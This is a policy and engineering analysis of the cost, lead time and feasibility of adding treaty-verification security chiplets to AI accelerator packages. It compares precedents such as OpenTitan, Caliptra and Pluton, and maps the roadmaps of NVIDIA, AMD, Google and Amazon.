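Suppose a vendor makes a million accelerators and attaches one security die to each. The table compares success rates of 99.5% and 99.9%. It uses a selling price of $30,000, the low end of a range that the newsletter The Business Engineer gives for the B200 without explaining where the range comes from.

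| | 99.5% success | 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|
| Packages scrapped per million | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Parts and packaging lost, per accelerator made | About $25 | About $5 |
| The same loss as a share of the price | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| Sales lost per accelerator made, if the vendor cannot replace scrapped packages | $150 | $30 |
| Lost sales as a share of the price | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The higher success rate is more realistic once production has settled. Jun He, who leads advanced packaging at TSMC, said in August 2026 that yields on 5.5-reticle packages consistently exceeded 98% and reached 99% for some products, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). Tom's Hardware concluded from a photograph that Rubin's package has two compute dies, eight memory stacks and one or two input/output chiplets. If a package like this with 12 attachments succeeds 98%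 of the time, each attachment succeeds about 99.8% of the time on average.

Early production is riskier. Epoch AI estimates that packaging failures added about $1,000 to the cost of each B200, with a wide range of $420 to $1,700. At $4,900 per failure, that would mean roughly one package in six failed. At a 98% yield, failures would have added about $100. A security die introduced at the start of a new generation would arrive when the vendor is losing the most packages and engineers would find it hardest to tell which die caused a failure.

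The other costs are small. If a wafer on an older process costs $6,000 and yields more than 6,000 dies of 10 mm², each die costs about a dollar. Its share of the B200's packaging cost, by area, would add $2 or $3. Including scrap, the side-link die would cost about 0.1% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would ordinarily accept a cost increase of 1% to 2%, rising to 5% if regulations demanded it and 20% with high-level political support.

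Some failures would ruin only the security die and leave the accelerator working. A vendor would want to sell those units instead of scrapping them, perhaps to customers outside the treaty. At a 99.5% success rate, up to 5,000 of every million accelerators might leave the factory without a working security chiplet, so auditors would need to count failed units as carefully as good ones.

### Testing

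Test equipment is another shared resource. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper did, and Rubin may take up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. With a security die, the factory would also have to check the die before assembly, confirm afterwards that it could communicate with the compute die, and record the public key that identifies it.

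If this took one extra minute per package, a million accelerators would take one test machine about 16,700 hours, or nearly two years of continuous work. A vendor could split that among a few machines. Recording the keys would be harder to arrange, because both governments would want witnesses at a step that now happens inside a private supply chain.

### Packaging capacity

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July 2026 that CoWoS capacity remained "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In August he said that TSMC had nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years and was "very close" to meeting demand, though he expected shortages of memory and of the insulating film used in package substrates to last for several years. CoWoS capacity was still in short supply in September, according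 to Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*.

Estimates of the total differ. Tom's Hardware, citing TrendForce, gives just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* cites a newspaper estimate of more than 130,000 and 200,000 for those years. TSMC may raise its CoWoS prices by as much as 20%, though it has not confirmed this. A 20% rise would add about $220 to the cost of a B200, several times what a side-link die would cost.

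A security die that fits into unused space consumes no extra wafers except through scrap. If every package on TSMC's lines carried one and 0.5% failed, the loss would be about 530 wafers a month at the lower estimate of 2026 capacity. A die that forces the interposer to grow would reduce output far more. If nine interposers fit on a wafer and a slightly larger outline reduced that to eight, output would fall by 11%, about 50 times the die's share of the area. In a shortage, vendors would object more to that loss than to the die's price.

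TSMC's planning schedule may also lengthen the lead time. TrendForce reports that the company intends to fix the validation conditions for a package one year before mass production, and to circulate them for comment six months before that. The 15-month path settles the layout only nine months before mass production. If TSMC applied the one-year rule to a security chiplet, that path would take 18 months.

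Intel's alternative, EMIB-T, uses silicon bridges in the substrate instead of a full interposer. TrendForce expects Google to adopt it in 2027, and Amazon is testing it. Focus Taiwan cites reported yields of about 90%, well below TSMC's figure, so a vendor moving to EMIB-T would have more yield loss to reduce before it wanted to add another die.

### Cheaper places to put it

A vendor that did not want to give up interposer space could put the security circuits elsewhere in the package. The lead times here extend the assumptions used for the earlier paths and do not include time for audits, corrections or the wait for a suitable product.

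There may be room for a security chiplet on the package substrate. A 9.5-reticle interposer will probably need a substrate of 120 by 150 mm, according to Tom's Hardware's account of TSMC's roadmap. The interposer would cover less than half of it, although other components use some of the remaining space. TSMC plans to start producing packages with an optical engine on the substrate in 2026, which is a precedent for adding a small part there. If redesigning the substrate took two months instead of the four needed for an interposer, the 15-month path would shrink to 13, unless TSMC's one-year rule removed the saving. Substrate wires are longer and coarser than interposer wires, so this location suits a side link. An attacker who opened the package could also reach them more easily.

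**An existing input/output die.** If Rubin's external links do run through separate chiplets, a vendor could add a guarantee processor to one of them. The package would need no extra attachment, and the processor would already be on the path to other GPUs and the host. Redesigning an input/output die would take about as long as making a new security die (25 months), while an interlock that requires changes to the compute die would take 30 months. As with an auditable block within the compute die, the drawback is that the vendor would control the silicon around the processor.

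Each stack of HBM sits on a logic die, called the base die, that manages its connections. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC will make advanced versions of this die on its N3P process, which could let them hold far more logic than older base dies. Petrie and Aarne like this location because the base die has direct access to the accelerator's working data, could take snapshots, and could move between accelerator designs more easily than most parts. Rubin's eight stacks would each handle about 2,750 gigabytes a second, which divides the hardest interlock into eight smaller ones. Each base die would handle data from only part of the workload, so the eight would have to combine their records.

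The base die would also take the longest. Allow 18 months for design, four in the factory, four to stack and qualify the memory, five for joint qualification and three for volume production:

18 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 3 = 34 months

The vendor might then have to wait for the next memory generation. Memory makers sell to several accelerator companies, so one finished design could spread faster than a chiplet made for a single vendor. But every memory supplier would need to adopt the circuits, or customers could avoid them by buying from a supplier that hadn't.

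### Which budget is likely to bind

The package has ample margin in area, edge, power and yield for a side-link die. The most likely obstacle is the need for a port on the compute die, followed by the vendor's reluctance to change a package it can barely make fast enough. A vendor could largely remove both obstacles at almost no cost by reserving a port early and leaving 17 mm² of the interposer empty.

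Heat and die edge are likely to be the limits for an interlock on the links between GPUs. A separate 10 mm² die would be marginal on a Rubin-class accelerator, and an input/output die is a better place for the interlock. On the memory path, die edge alone rules out a small separate die. That interlock belongs in the memory's base dies or in the compute die, where the other state would again depend on the accelerator's vendor or its suppliers. A treaty that needs hardware soon would therefore have to start with a side-link die and find another way to check the measurements the accelerator passes to it.

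## How fast have earlier hardware security features reached the market?

The lead times above are sums of engineering steps, which tend to leave out whatever goes wrong, so earlier security hardware is useful as a rough check. Each of the five cases below has three dates: the public announcement, the first product with the feature in its silicon, and the point at which a large class of new machines came with the feature switched on. The last date matters most to a treaty, because only working security chiplets count toward coverage.

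The five features are the closest precedents for a security chiplet because each is hardware that holds keys and attests to, or protects, what a computer does. None is a separate die inside an accelerator package.

### OpenTitan: a chip made twice

OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust, a small chip that checks that a machine starts only with approved code. Google began shipping devices with root-of-trust chips bought from suppliers in 2009. According to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), the company had concluded by 2014 that it needed to see a chip's whole design to be sure its products were secure, but suppliers gave it little or no access. A treaty partner would likewise object if it could not inspect the design of a rival's security die.

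Work on OpenTitan started in 2018, and Google announced the project publicly in November 2019 (*OpenTitan*, 2019). A year later the project seemed close to a chip, and Google promised more about the first tape-out "in the coming months" (*OpenTitan at One Year*, 2020). But the partners did not freeze the logic design until June 2023, thirty months after that promise (Google, *OpenTitan RTL freeze*, 2023).

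OpenTitan's first chip was a trial version, taped out in November 2023 and validated in February 2024, according to the project's timeline. The engineers then reworked the design before making it in volume. According to lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains OpenTitan, they made dozens of changes, which included shrinking the circuits, repairing several communication ports, adding longer cryptographic hashes, and replacing random-number generators whose output an attacker might have been able to guess. Fabrication of the production chip began in February 2025, when Google expected Chromebooks to carry it within the year. The first Chromebooks with the chip arrived in March 2026, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). Google still had to bring the chip into its data centres, which it hoped to do later in 2026.

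OpenTitan's first product came 76 months after its announcement, and most of that time was spent developing the chip. Going from production fabrication to Chromebooks took 13 months, the same time that the 25-month path allows for everything after the security die's design is complete. That path doesn't include a trial chip, which added 20 months for OpenTitan between the design freeze in June 2023 and the start of production. A security die that went through a similar second version would take 45 months instead of 25.

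A vendor with one team and one customer would probably move faster than the OpenTitan coalition, which also had to work out how to develop a chip in the open. But after about five years of work, the design OpenTitan released for its trial version still had known faults in secondary functions, which the designers left for software to work around.

### Caliptra: a specification before a chip

Caliptra does a similar job from inside a larger chip. It is a block of circuitry that a vendor can copy into a processor, GPU or storage controller, where it gives the device an identity and signs a record of the firmware the device loaded. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA backed Caliptra, which was announced on 18 October 2022 (Shah, 2022, *Hardware Makers Standardize Server Chip Security With Caliptra*).

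When the companies announced Caliptra, they released only the version 0.5 specifications, with the circuit code to come later (Russinovich, *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*). The CHIPS Alliance is the industry body that hosts the project. The roadmap in its *Caliptra* (2025) places version 1.0 in February 2024, 16 months after the announcement, and version 2.0 in April 2025. The next version was due in September 2025, and the alliance released it in mid-October (CHIPS Alliance, 2025).

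A vendor still has to design a chip around the code. By Dean's two-year estimate, an accelerator whose design began when version 1.0 was released would have arrived in early 2026. Several revisions of the code followed, but a team that had already frozen its chip design could not easily adopt them.

It is hard to establish how far Caliptra has spread. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), written for Microsoft, claimed "broad adoption" since version 1.0 but named no chip. ServeTheHome reports that ASPEED's AST2700, a chip for managing servers remotely, includes Caliptra. Axiado offers it as an option in its security chips.

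Four years after four of the industry's largest companies agreed on the Caliptra design, it is difficult to name an accelerator that uses it. At the launch in 2022, engineers gave SemiAnalysis the impression that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in every computing, networking and storage chip they bought for their data centres (*Caliptra*). When AMD (2026) launched its MI400 accelerators, it advertised secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs but did not mention Caliptra. This is weak evidence that the chips lack it, because a launch announcement could leave it out. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* says the larger MI400 model has a silicon root of trust, which might or might not be Caliptra.

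### Pluton: shipped and switched off

Microsoft's Pluton is a security processor built into a PC's main chip. It stores keys and checks start-up code. A separate chip on the circuit board had usually done this work, but an attacker with a probe can tap the wires to a separate chip. Microsoft used the technology in its Xbox consoles before announcing a PC version in November 2020, with AMD, Intel and Qualcomm as partners.

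AMD built Pluton into its Ryzen 6000 laptop processors, which came out in early 2022, about 15 months after Microsoft announced the technology. But Lenovo turned Pluton off by default in its first ThinkPads with those processors, and Dell said it did not fit the company's approach to security. PC makers could do without Pluton because Windows accepted the older kind of security chip. Intel, though a partner from the beginning, did not put Pluton into a laptop processor until 2024.

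Microsoft ended the stalemate in May 2024, when it introduced Copilot+ PCs, a premium category for machines with AI features, and required Pluton to be on by default in all of them. They went on sale that June, 28 months after the first Ryzen chips with Pluton and 43 months after Pluton was announced. The rule did not cover older and cheaper PCs.

### NVIDIA's confidential computing: hardware waiting for software

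The H100 was the first GPU NVIDIA sold with confidential computing, which encrypts data in use. NVIDIA announced the chip in March 2022 and its partners began shipping servers with it that October, so the circuits for confidential computing reached the market within seven months of the announcement.

Customers could do little with NVIDIA's GPU security features at first. A GPU can keep data secret only if the processor sending it data does too. That required a recent AMD or Intel server chip with its own protected mode, along with matching drivers, firmware and cloud software. NVIDIA offered early access in 2023 and declared the feature generally available in the spring of 2024, about 18 months after the first servers shipped. Microsoft opened a cloud service based on it to all customers that autumn.

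The H100's version also did not encrypt the NVLink traffic between GPUs, which mattered for large models. NVIDIA added that encryption with Blackwell. In both generations, operators choose whether to turn confidential computing on, and most appear to leave it off. The feature protects data from whoever operates the machine, so a company that trains models on its own hardware in its own building gains little from it.

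The H100 shows that security hardware can still be useful when it ships before its software is ready. NVIDIA gave every chip a private key at the factory, so once the software was ready, operators could turn the feature on in GPUs they had bought more than a year earlier. A vendor could likewise ship security dies before a treaty existed and let the parties activate them later, but the parties would then have to trust keys created without foreign witnesses.

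### A case with one owner

Microsoft's Azure Integrated HSM reached the market fastest of the five. A hardware security module (HSM) stores and protects encryption keys. Cloud companies used to keep HSMs in central clusters that other servers reached over the network, but Microsoft designed a small version that sits in each server. Microsoft announced the chip in late 2024, according to TechRadar's *Who says crime doesn't pay?*, and Microsoft (2025) described it as deployed in all new Azure servers in 2025.

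Here the company that designed the chip also owned the servers and wrote the software, and it needed nobody's permission. It also made its announcement near the end of the work, so the interval leaves out the years of design. The H100's seven-month interval leaves them out too. Because the intervals in the table exclude the early part of the lead time, a short one is weak evidence of how quickly a vendor could develop a feature from scratch.

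| Case | Announced | First product | On by default in a large class of machines | Months to first product | Months to default use | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Integrated HSM | Nov 2024 | 2025 | 2025 | 13 at most | 13 at most | None visible after the announcement |
| NVIDIA confidential computing | Mar 2022 | Oct 2022 | Not yet | 7 | More than 55 | Software, then customers |
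| Pluton | Nov 2020 | Early 2022 | June 2024 | About 15 | 43 | Customers |
| Caliptra | Oct 2022 | No public date | Not established | More than 16 | More than 48 | Specification and code |
| OpenTitan | Nov 2019 | Mar 2026 | Not yet | 76 | More than 83 | Silicon |
| Median | | | | About 15 | More than 48 | |
| Range | | | | 7 or less to 76 | 13 or less to more than 83 | |

The dates for Pluton and NVIDIA are approximate, but an error of a month would make little difference. Open-ended figures are counted to October 2026. Caliptra's missing date does not affect the first median, because version 1.0 took 16 months and any chip containing it must have taken longer. The second median is less certain. If Microsoft's claim of broad adoption in October 2025 means default use, Caliptra's figure would be 36 months and the median would fall to 43.

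### How much five cases can tell

The five cases are of very little use as a base rate. If they were a random sample of security features, a sixth feature would have a one-in-six chance of taking longer than all of them and a one-in-six chance of being quicker. It would therefore have a one-in-three chance of falling outside their range, which already runs from about half a year to more than six years.

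These projects are well-known ones that survived, not a random sample. Security features that vendors quietly dropped have no launch posts, so they are missing. The projects are also not independent of one another, since Microsoft was involved in three, Google was involved in two, and engineers are adapting parts of OpenTitan for use in Caliptra. The medians also mix laptops with servers, and features that customers could refuse with one that they could not.

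The causes of delay are more useful than the medians. Only OpenTitan spent most of its time on the silicon. Customers had Pluton and confidential computing long before they used them, and the critical path for a new die doesn't include that lag. If a vendor shipped a new die in the estimated 31 months, using an existing interface and a cooperative audit, and the software then lagged by 18 months as NVIDIA's did, the first useful report from the die would come after 49 months. Engineers could write much of the software earlier, on emulators, but only if somebody had already settled what the die should report.

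### Reasons a treaty die could be faster

The chiplet's designers could use OpenTitan or Caliptra as the part that holds keys and signs statements, whereas OpenTitan's designers had to start from scratch in 2018. Bryankel puts the complete Caliptra subsystem at about 1.64 million logic gates, which would occupy 0.8 mm² at half a square micron per gate, a typical figure for an inexpensive 28-nanometre process. Even if memory and wiring tripled that area, the block would fill only about a quarter of the hypothetical 10 mm² die. If reuse cut the design time from 12 months to six, the 25-month path would shrink to 19 months.

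The open designs have also had some of the scrutiny that a treaty would need, and auditors from two governments could start from the results. Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group to examine Caliptra before version 1.0, and NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023) covers two months of work. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, tested OpenTitan's engineering and production chips against strong attacks. Its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the tests led to several hardening measures.

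Requiring security chiplets would speed adoption even more. Pluton spread slowly while it was optional for PC makers, then became standard in a whole class of machines within weeks of Microsoft requiring it. A law could do the same for accelerators, and a government has more leverage over a chip vendor than Microsoft has over Dell.

### Reasons it could be slower

Every outside reviewer in these cases had the designers' cooperation and shared their goal. NCC Group's client, for example, was one of Caliptra's founders. A Chinese laboratory examining an American chip, or an American laboratory examining a Chinese one, would have to consider that the maker had hidden something, and would probably want to take apart far more chips than these reviewers did. Publishing the design would not settle whether something was hidden in the chips. Fraunhofer could study all of OpenTitan's source code and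 still had to test the physical chips.

The open-source blocks also cover only the easier part of the job. Caliptra can sign a record of which firmware an accelerator loaded, but neither it nor OpenTitan counts the arithmetic in a training run. Counting it would require new circuits, which are the reason OpenTitan took so long. The finished OpenTitan chip is also made to sit on a circuit board, so it would need a new physical interface before it could go inside a chip package.

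Pluton and confidential computing protect the machine's owner, yet many owners did not bother to use them. A treaty die would instead give a foreign government information about the owner. If the law required the die, owners could not simply leave it off, but they would have reasons to find faults with it, ask for exemptions and delay upgrades, and their own government might be slow to stop them.

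## Which NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon generations could carry a security chiplet first?

A vendor that decided in January 2027 to add a security chiplet would most likely ship it in the second half of 2029, in a product that none of these four companies has yet described publicly. A finished security die and a spare port could bring the date forward to 2028, and a slow audit could push it back to 2030. If the vendor decided in January 2029 instead, each date would be two years later. These estimates depend on when each vendor's next products ship and how long before shipping the vendor finalizes its designs.

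### NVIDIA's roadmap

In 2023 NVIDIA resumed publishing roadmaps several years ahead so that customers could arrange land, power and cooling in time (The Next Platform, *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*, 2026). The company plans a new GPU architecture every couple of years and updates its AI GPUs every year (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs*, 2026). That schedule puts Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028.

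Rubin arrived on schedule. It brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Volume shipments therefore began around August, slightly later than Quartr's summary had placed them. NVIDIA calls this the fastest ramp in its history, although Rubin made up less than a fifth of the quarter's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue. Unnamed industry sources in World Journal's *後黃仁勳時代 Nvidia VR傳延後放量* say a shortage of HBM4, the newest memory, has pushed the main ramp from the end of 2026 into the first half of 2027. Both accounts could be true, since Rubin's ramp could be NVIDIA's fastest and still be behind plan.

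NVIDIA's plans for Rubin Ultra have changed more. In March 2026 it planned a package with four compute dies and a terabyte of memory, and a new rack called Kyber to hold 144 of these packages. By the summer it had reportedly replaced the four-die package with a two-die one. SemiAnalysis also estimated that Kyber had slipped by more than a year, to 2028, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026) reports that the cause was a large circuit board inside the rack that was very hard to make, and that NVIDIA replied that its roadmap had not changed. A week later Jensen Huang repeated that the roadmap was intact but did not address the Kyber rumour, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (2026).

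Huang resigned in November. His interim successor, Colette Kress, told investors that month that the roadmap was "on track", which does not settle how many dies Rubin Ultra will have. NVIDIA has since announced Rubin HPC, a chip for scientific computing due in 2028. It will have more than 50,000 processing cores, compared with 28,672 in today's Rubin, so Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) infers that it needs more compute dies, perhaps four. If so, NVIDIA expects to be able to make in 2028 the kind of package it reportedly gave up for 2027.

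Feynman, also due in 2028, will stack dies and use custom HBM. NVIDIA has announced nothing after it, though The Next Platform expects a Feynman Ultra. NVIDIA unveiled Rubin CPX, a processor for very long inputs, in September 2025 and left it off the roadmap six months later. A security chiplet designed for a single product could be lost if NVIDIA dropped that product.

### AMD, Google and Amazon

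AMD has published plans further ahead than NVIDIA has. In July 2026, AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) announced that Helios, a rack of 72 MI455X GPUs from the MI400 series, was in production. AMD had promised Helios for the third quarter of that year. The MI500 series is due in 2027 and the MI600 in 2028, and AMD says it will continue yearly releases through 2030. The MI500 will use a 2-nanometre process and a newer type of memory, according to Wccftech's *AMD Confirms Next-Gen MI500 Built On An Advanced 2nm Node* (2026).

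AMD's customers are taking longer to deploy Helios. OpenAI expected its first racks to come online in the fourth quarter of 2026 and deployments to accelerate during 2027. In late October, AMD said that Meta had installed its first racks and was testing them. By early December, AMD had named HPE as the latest manufacturer to ship the rack. AMD met its date, but most of the MI400 volume will come in 2027.

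Google and Amazon do not publish dated plans several years ahead. Google announced its eighth TPU generation in April 2026, with one chip for training and another for inference, and said both would be available later that year. It has recently released about one generation a year, so the estimates below assume a ninth in late 2027, a tenth in late 2028 and so on.

Amazon made Trainium3 generally available in December 2025. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in April 2026 that Trainium4 was about 18 months from broad availability, which would be around October 2027. That is almost two years after Trainium3, so we assume Trainium5 will follow in late 2029. If Amazon returned to yearly releases, its dates would match Google's.

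### Inferring the design freeze

Vendors do not publish freeze dates, so the dates can only be estimated by working backwards from shipments. The critical paths set out earlier allow six to 12 months for logic design after the freeze, four months in the factory, five for joint qualification and three for volume production. Vendors therefore have to settle a compute die's connections to other dies 18 to 24 months before the first volume shipments.

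Vendors can finalize the package layout later than the compute die. Making an interposer, qualifying the package and starting volume production take 12 months in total, or 15 if TSMC enforces its rule of fixing conditions a year before mass production. A vendor can add a security chiplet this late only if the compute die already has a suitable port.

The table assumes that NVIDIA and AMD begin volume shipments each September and Google each November. Only Rubin's date comes from reported shipments.

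| Product | First volume shipments | Compute die freezes | Package layout freezes | Likely state in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | Aug 2026 | Aug 2024 to Feb 2025 | May to Aug 2025 | Closed |
| NVIDIA Rubin Ultra | Sept 2027 | Sept 2025 to Mar 2026 | June to Sept 2026 | Closed |
| NVIDIA Feynman | Sept 2028 | Sept 2026 to Mar 2027 | June to Sept 2027 | Compute die probably closed, layout open |
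| AMD MI400 | Sept 2026 | Sept 2024 to Mar 2025 | June to Sept 2025 | Closed |
| AMD MI500 | Sept 2027 | Sept 2025 to Mar 2026 | June to Sept 2026 | Closed |
| AMD MI600 | Sept 2028 | Sept 2026 to Mar 2027 | June to Sept 2027 | Compute die probably closed, layout open |
| Google TPU, ninth generation | Nov 2027 | Nov 2025 to May 2026 | Aug to Nov 2026 | Closed |
| Google TPU, tenth generation | Nov 2028 | Nov 2026 to May 2027 | Aug to Nov 2027 | Compute die uncertain, layout open |
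| Amazon Trainium4 | Oct 2027 | Oct 2025 to Apr 2026 | July to Oct 2026 | Closed |
| Amazon Trainium5 | Oct 2029 | Oct 2027 to Apr 2028 | July to Oct 2028 | Open |

Public remarks, a rough check on these dates, suggest that the real freezes come early in each range or even before it. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in June 2025 that the company was already "deep in the development" of its 2027 rack, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AMD unwraps 2027 AI plans*. That was 27 months before the assumed shipping date, and under the schedule above the project would have been only about three months old. Amazon said in December 2025 that Trainium4 would support NVLink Fusion, NVIDIA's scheme for connecting other companies' chips to its own links, so it had chosen a major interface at least 22 months before the chip's assumed shipping date. Huang described Feynman's stacked dies in March 2026, some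 30 months before theirs. The table therefore treats the compute dies of Feynman and the MI600 as probably closed, although their freeze ranges run into 2027.

Google's timing is harder to predict. Its eighth generation is current, so Dean's N+2 rule of thumb suggests the tenth could be the first to carry a security chiplet, but a decision made in early 2027 would be close to the deadline.

The reported change to Rubin Ultra, only 14 or 15 months before its assumed shipping date, shows that a vendor can alter a package late if it has to. But NVIDIA fell back on a layout much like the one it was about to ship in Rubin, and adding an unfamiliar die that late would be riskier.

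### The first generation each vendor could reach

The fast, middle and slow cases are three of the lead times estimated earlier. The fast case is 18 months, for a proven security die with a cooperative audit. The middle case is 31 months, for a new die on an existing interface, also with a cooperative audit. The slow case is 43 months, for a new die if the auditors start late.

If work started in January 2027, the die would be ready for volume shipments in July 2028, August 2029 or August 2030. If it started in January 2029, the die would be ready in July 2030, August 2031 or August 2032. The table lists the first product due on or after each date.

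| Decision date | Vendor | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | NVIDIA | Feynman, 2028 | 2029 product | 2030 product |
| | AMD | MI600, 2028 | 2029 product | 2030 product |
| | Google | Tenth generation, 2028 | Eleventh generation, 2029 | Twelfth generation, 2030 |
| | Amazon | Trainium5, 2029 | Trainium5, 2029 | Trainium6, 2031 |
| January 2029 | NVIDIA | 2030 product | 2031 product | 2032 product |
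| | AMD | 2030 product | 2031 product | 2032 product |
| | Google | Twelfth generation, 2030 | Thirteenth generation, 2031 | Fourteenth generation, 2032 |
| | Amazon | Trainium6, 2031 | Trainium6, 2031 | Trainium7, 2033 |

The fast case for a January 2027 decision gives the earliest date a security chiplet could ship, not a forecast. Nobody is known to have a proven security die for an accelerator package. Feynman and the MI600 would also need to have a suitable port already, because their compute dies are probably closed to design changes. Neither NVIDIA nor AMD has said that these chips include one.

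The middle case is the most plausible for 2027. The port is less of a problem in this case because the designs of the 2029 compute dies should stay open to changes until at least September 2027. The security and compute teams would have at least eight months to agree on the connection, and adding the port would then not delay the compute die.

But that schedule has little slack. The security die would be ready one month before the assumed launch at NVIDIA and AMD, two months before Amazon's and three before Google's. One functional correction would delay the die to January 2030, so it would miss all four launches and might have to wait until late 2030, or late 2031 at Amazon. A vendor could shorten that wait by fitting blank silicon in the reserved space and switching to the real die when it was ready, but every accelerator sold before the switch would add to the legacy fleet.

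Preparation could recover much of the time lost by deciding late. If, by January 2029, a government has paid for a finished, audited design and the vendors have put a spare port in their 2030 compute dies, the fast case becomes realistic even if nobody commits to a treaty die until then. NVIDIA, AMD and Google could then ship in 2030, only a year later than the middle case for a vendor that starts in 2027.

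### How ready each design is

AMD's packages look the easiest to alter. The MI455X combines 2-nanometre and 3-nanometre silicon, according to AMD (2026). Each die is made with a single manufacturing process, so the package must already hold at least two kinds of logic die. AMD has also said it wants to accept other companies' dies through the UCIe standard.

AMD's product variants don't necessarily show that it can change an accelerator's layout. The MI450X has 288 gigabytes of memory instead of 432 but the same peak memory bandwidth, according to PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs*. The most likely explanation is that AMD put shorter memory stacks in the same positions, which would leave the layout unchanged. The custom GPU that AMD is making for Meta is better evidence, because it shows that a large enough buyer can get its own version of an AMD accelerator. Meta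 was also an early customer in defining the MI450 architecture, and its requirements are influencing the MI500. A buyer that wanted a security chiplet would need to be involved that early.

NVIDIA, which relies on private links between its own dies, would have more to change. Feynman will probably be a poor place to start, because World Journal's sources expect it to combine a new TSMC process, power delivered through the back of the chip, direct bonding between stacked dies, and a new generation of memory. If the first packages failed, engineers would already have many possible causes to check. Feynman might have some extra space, though. heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (2026) describes a roadmap sketch in which the stacked GPU looks much smaller than Rubin, which might free some space beside it. A 2029 refresh of Feynman, made after a year of production,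 would be a better time to add a die.

Feynman's custom HBM could eventually help with the hardest job, guarding the memory path. If NVIDIA can influence the design of the memory's base die, it could place an interlock there. The 34 months estimated earlier for that route would run from January 2027 to November 2029, so the 2030 product would probably be the first that could include the interlock.

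NVIDIA now also ships accelerators that are not GPUs, based on technology from Groq, a company that specialises in running trained models quickly. It plans new versions for 2027 and 2028. The Next Platform puts a rack of 256 of these chips at 315 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic, or about 160 H100e. A treaty that required the security chiplet only in NVIDIA's GPUs would not cover these racks.

Google designs TPUs with partners such as Broadcom and controls most of the hardware and software around them. It can also build on OpenTitan. Its packaging is changing, though. If TrendForce is right that Google will adopt Intel's EMIB-T in 2027, Google will have to deal with the new packaging's early problems in the ninth generation, and the eleventh, in 2029, should benefit from two years of experience.

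Google also has more outside customers to satisfy than it used to, because it now sells TPU systems as well as renting time on them. Those sales contributed to Google Cloud's 103% revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). A company that buys a TPU system for its own data center could object to a foreign state's security die, just as an NVIDIA customer could.

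Amazon designs Trainium through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs and is its own largest customer. Trainium4's support for NVLink Fusion may make it a useful precedent, because NVIDIA offers that technology as a chiplet that other companies can build into their packages. If Amazon uses the chiplet, it will have solved several of the problems that a security die raises, such as sharing layout data with another company and testing a part it did not design. However, the gap between Trainium generations is long, so missing the deadline for one would delay a security chiplet by up to two years.

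### The cost of a delay

A side-link security die would add too little material cost to matter much to a vendor. At about 0.1% of an accelerator's price, it would cost NVIDIA at most $130 million on the $130 billion of revenue it expects next quarter. A one-week delay to a launch on Rubin's scale would postpone about $1.5 billion in sales, more than ten times as much, though NVIDIA might make up some of that by selling older chips in the meantime.

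Introducing a new package is expensive even without an extra die. NVIDIA expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% next quarter as Rubin shipments grow, a difference of roughly $4 billion on the expected revenue. It has also committed to $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, of which it expects $203 billion to fall due in its next fiscal year. It attributes most of the latest increase in these commitments to multi-year memory contracts. If adding a security chiplet delayed a product, NVIDIA would be paying for memory it couldn't yet use.

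NVIDIA's participation matters most, but its change of leadership could make a January 2027 decision less likely. The board is still looking for a permanent chief executive, and an interim one has little reason to commit the company to politically sensitive hardware.

### Fear of back doors

NVIDIA is the only one of the four vendors with a well-known public position on government controls in its chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, and NVIDIA denied there were any. Days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that NVIDIA's GPUs have no such features and should never have them, because a built-in control gives hackers and hostile states a single point to attack. He did not object to monitoring and diagnostic software that customers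 knowingly choose to use.

Reber's argument is strongest against a security chiplet that enforces rules. If a guarantee processor could stop the accelerator on instructions from a group of states, it would be a kill switch, however many signatures the instruction needed. A die that only signed reports, with the owner's knowledge and a published design, would be closer to the monitoring he accepts. Reber was writing about proposals from US policymakers, not a treaty that bound both sides. But a treaty would make the die compulsory, so owners would not have the choice he considered essential.

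AMD, Google and Amazon have made no comparably prominent statements on the subject, and none of the four has a known position on a die for treaty verification. AMD, Google and NVIDIA backed Caliptra, but that is weak evidence of how they would view a die that reports on the machine's owner to someone else.

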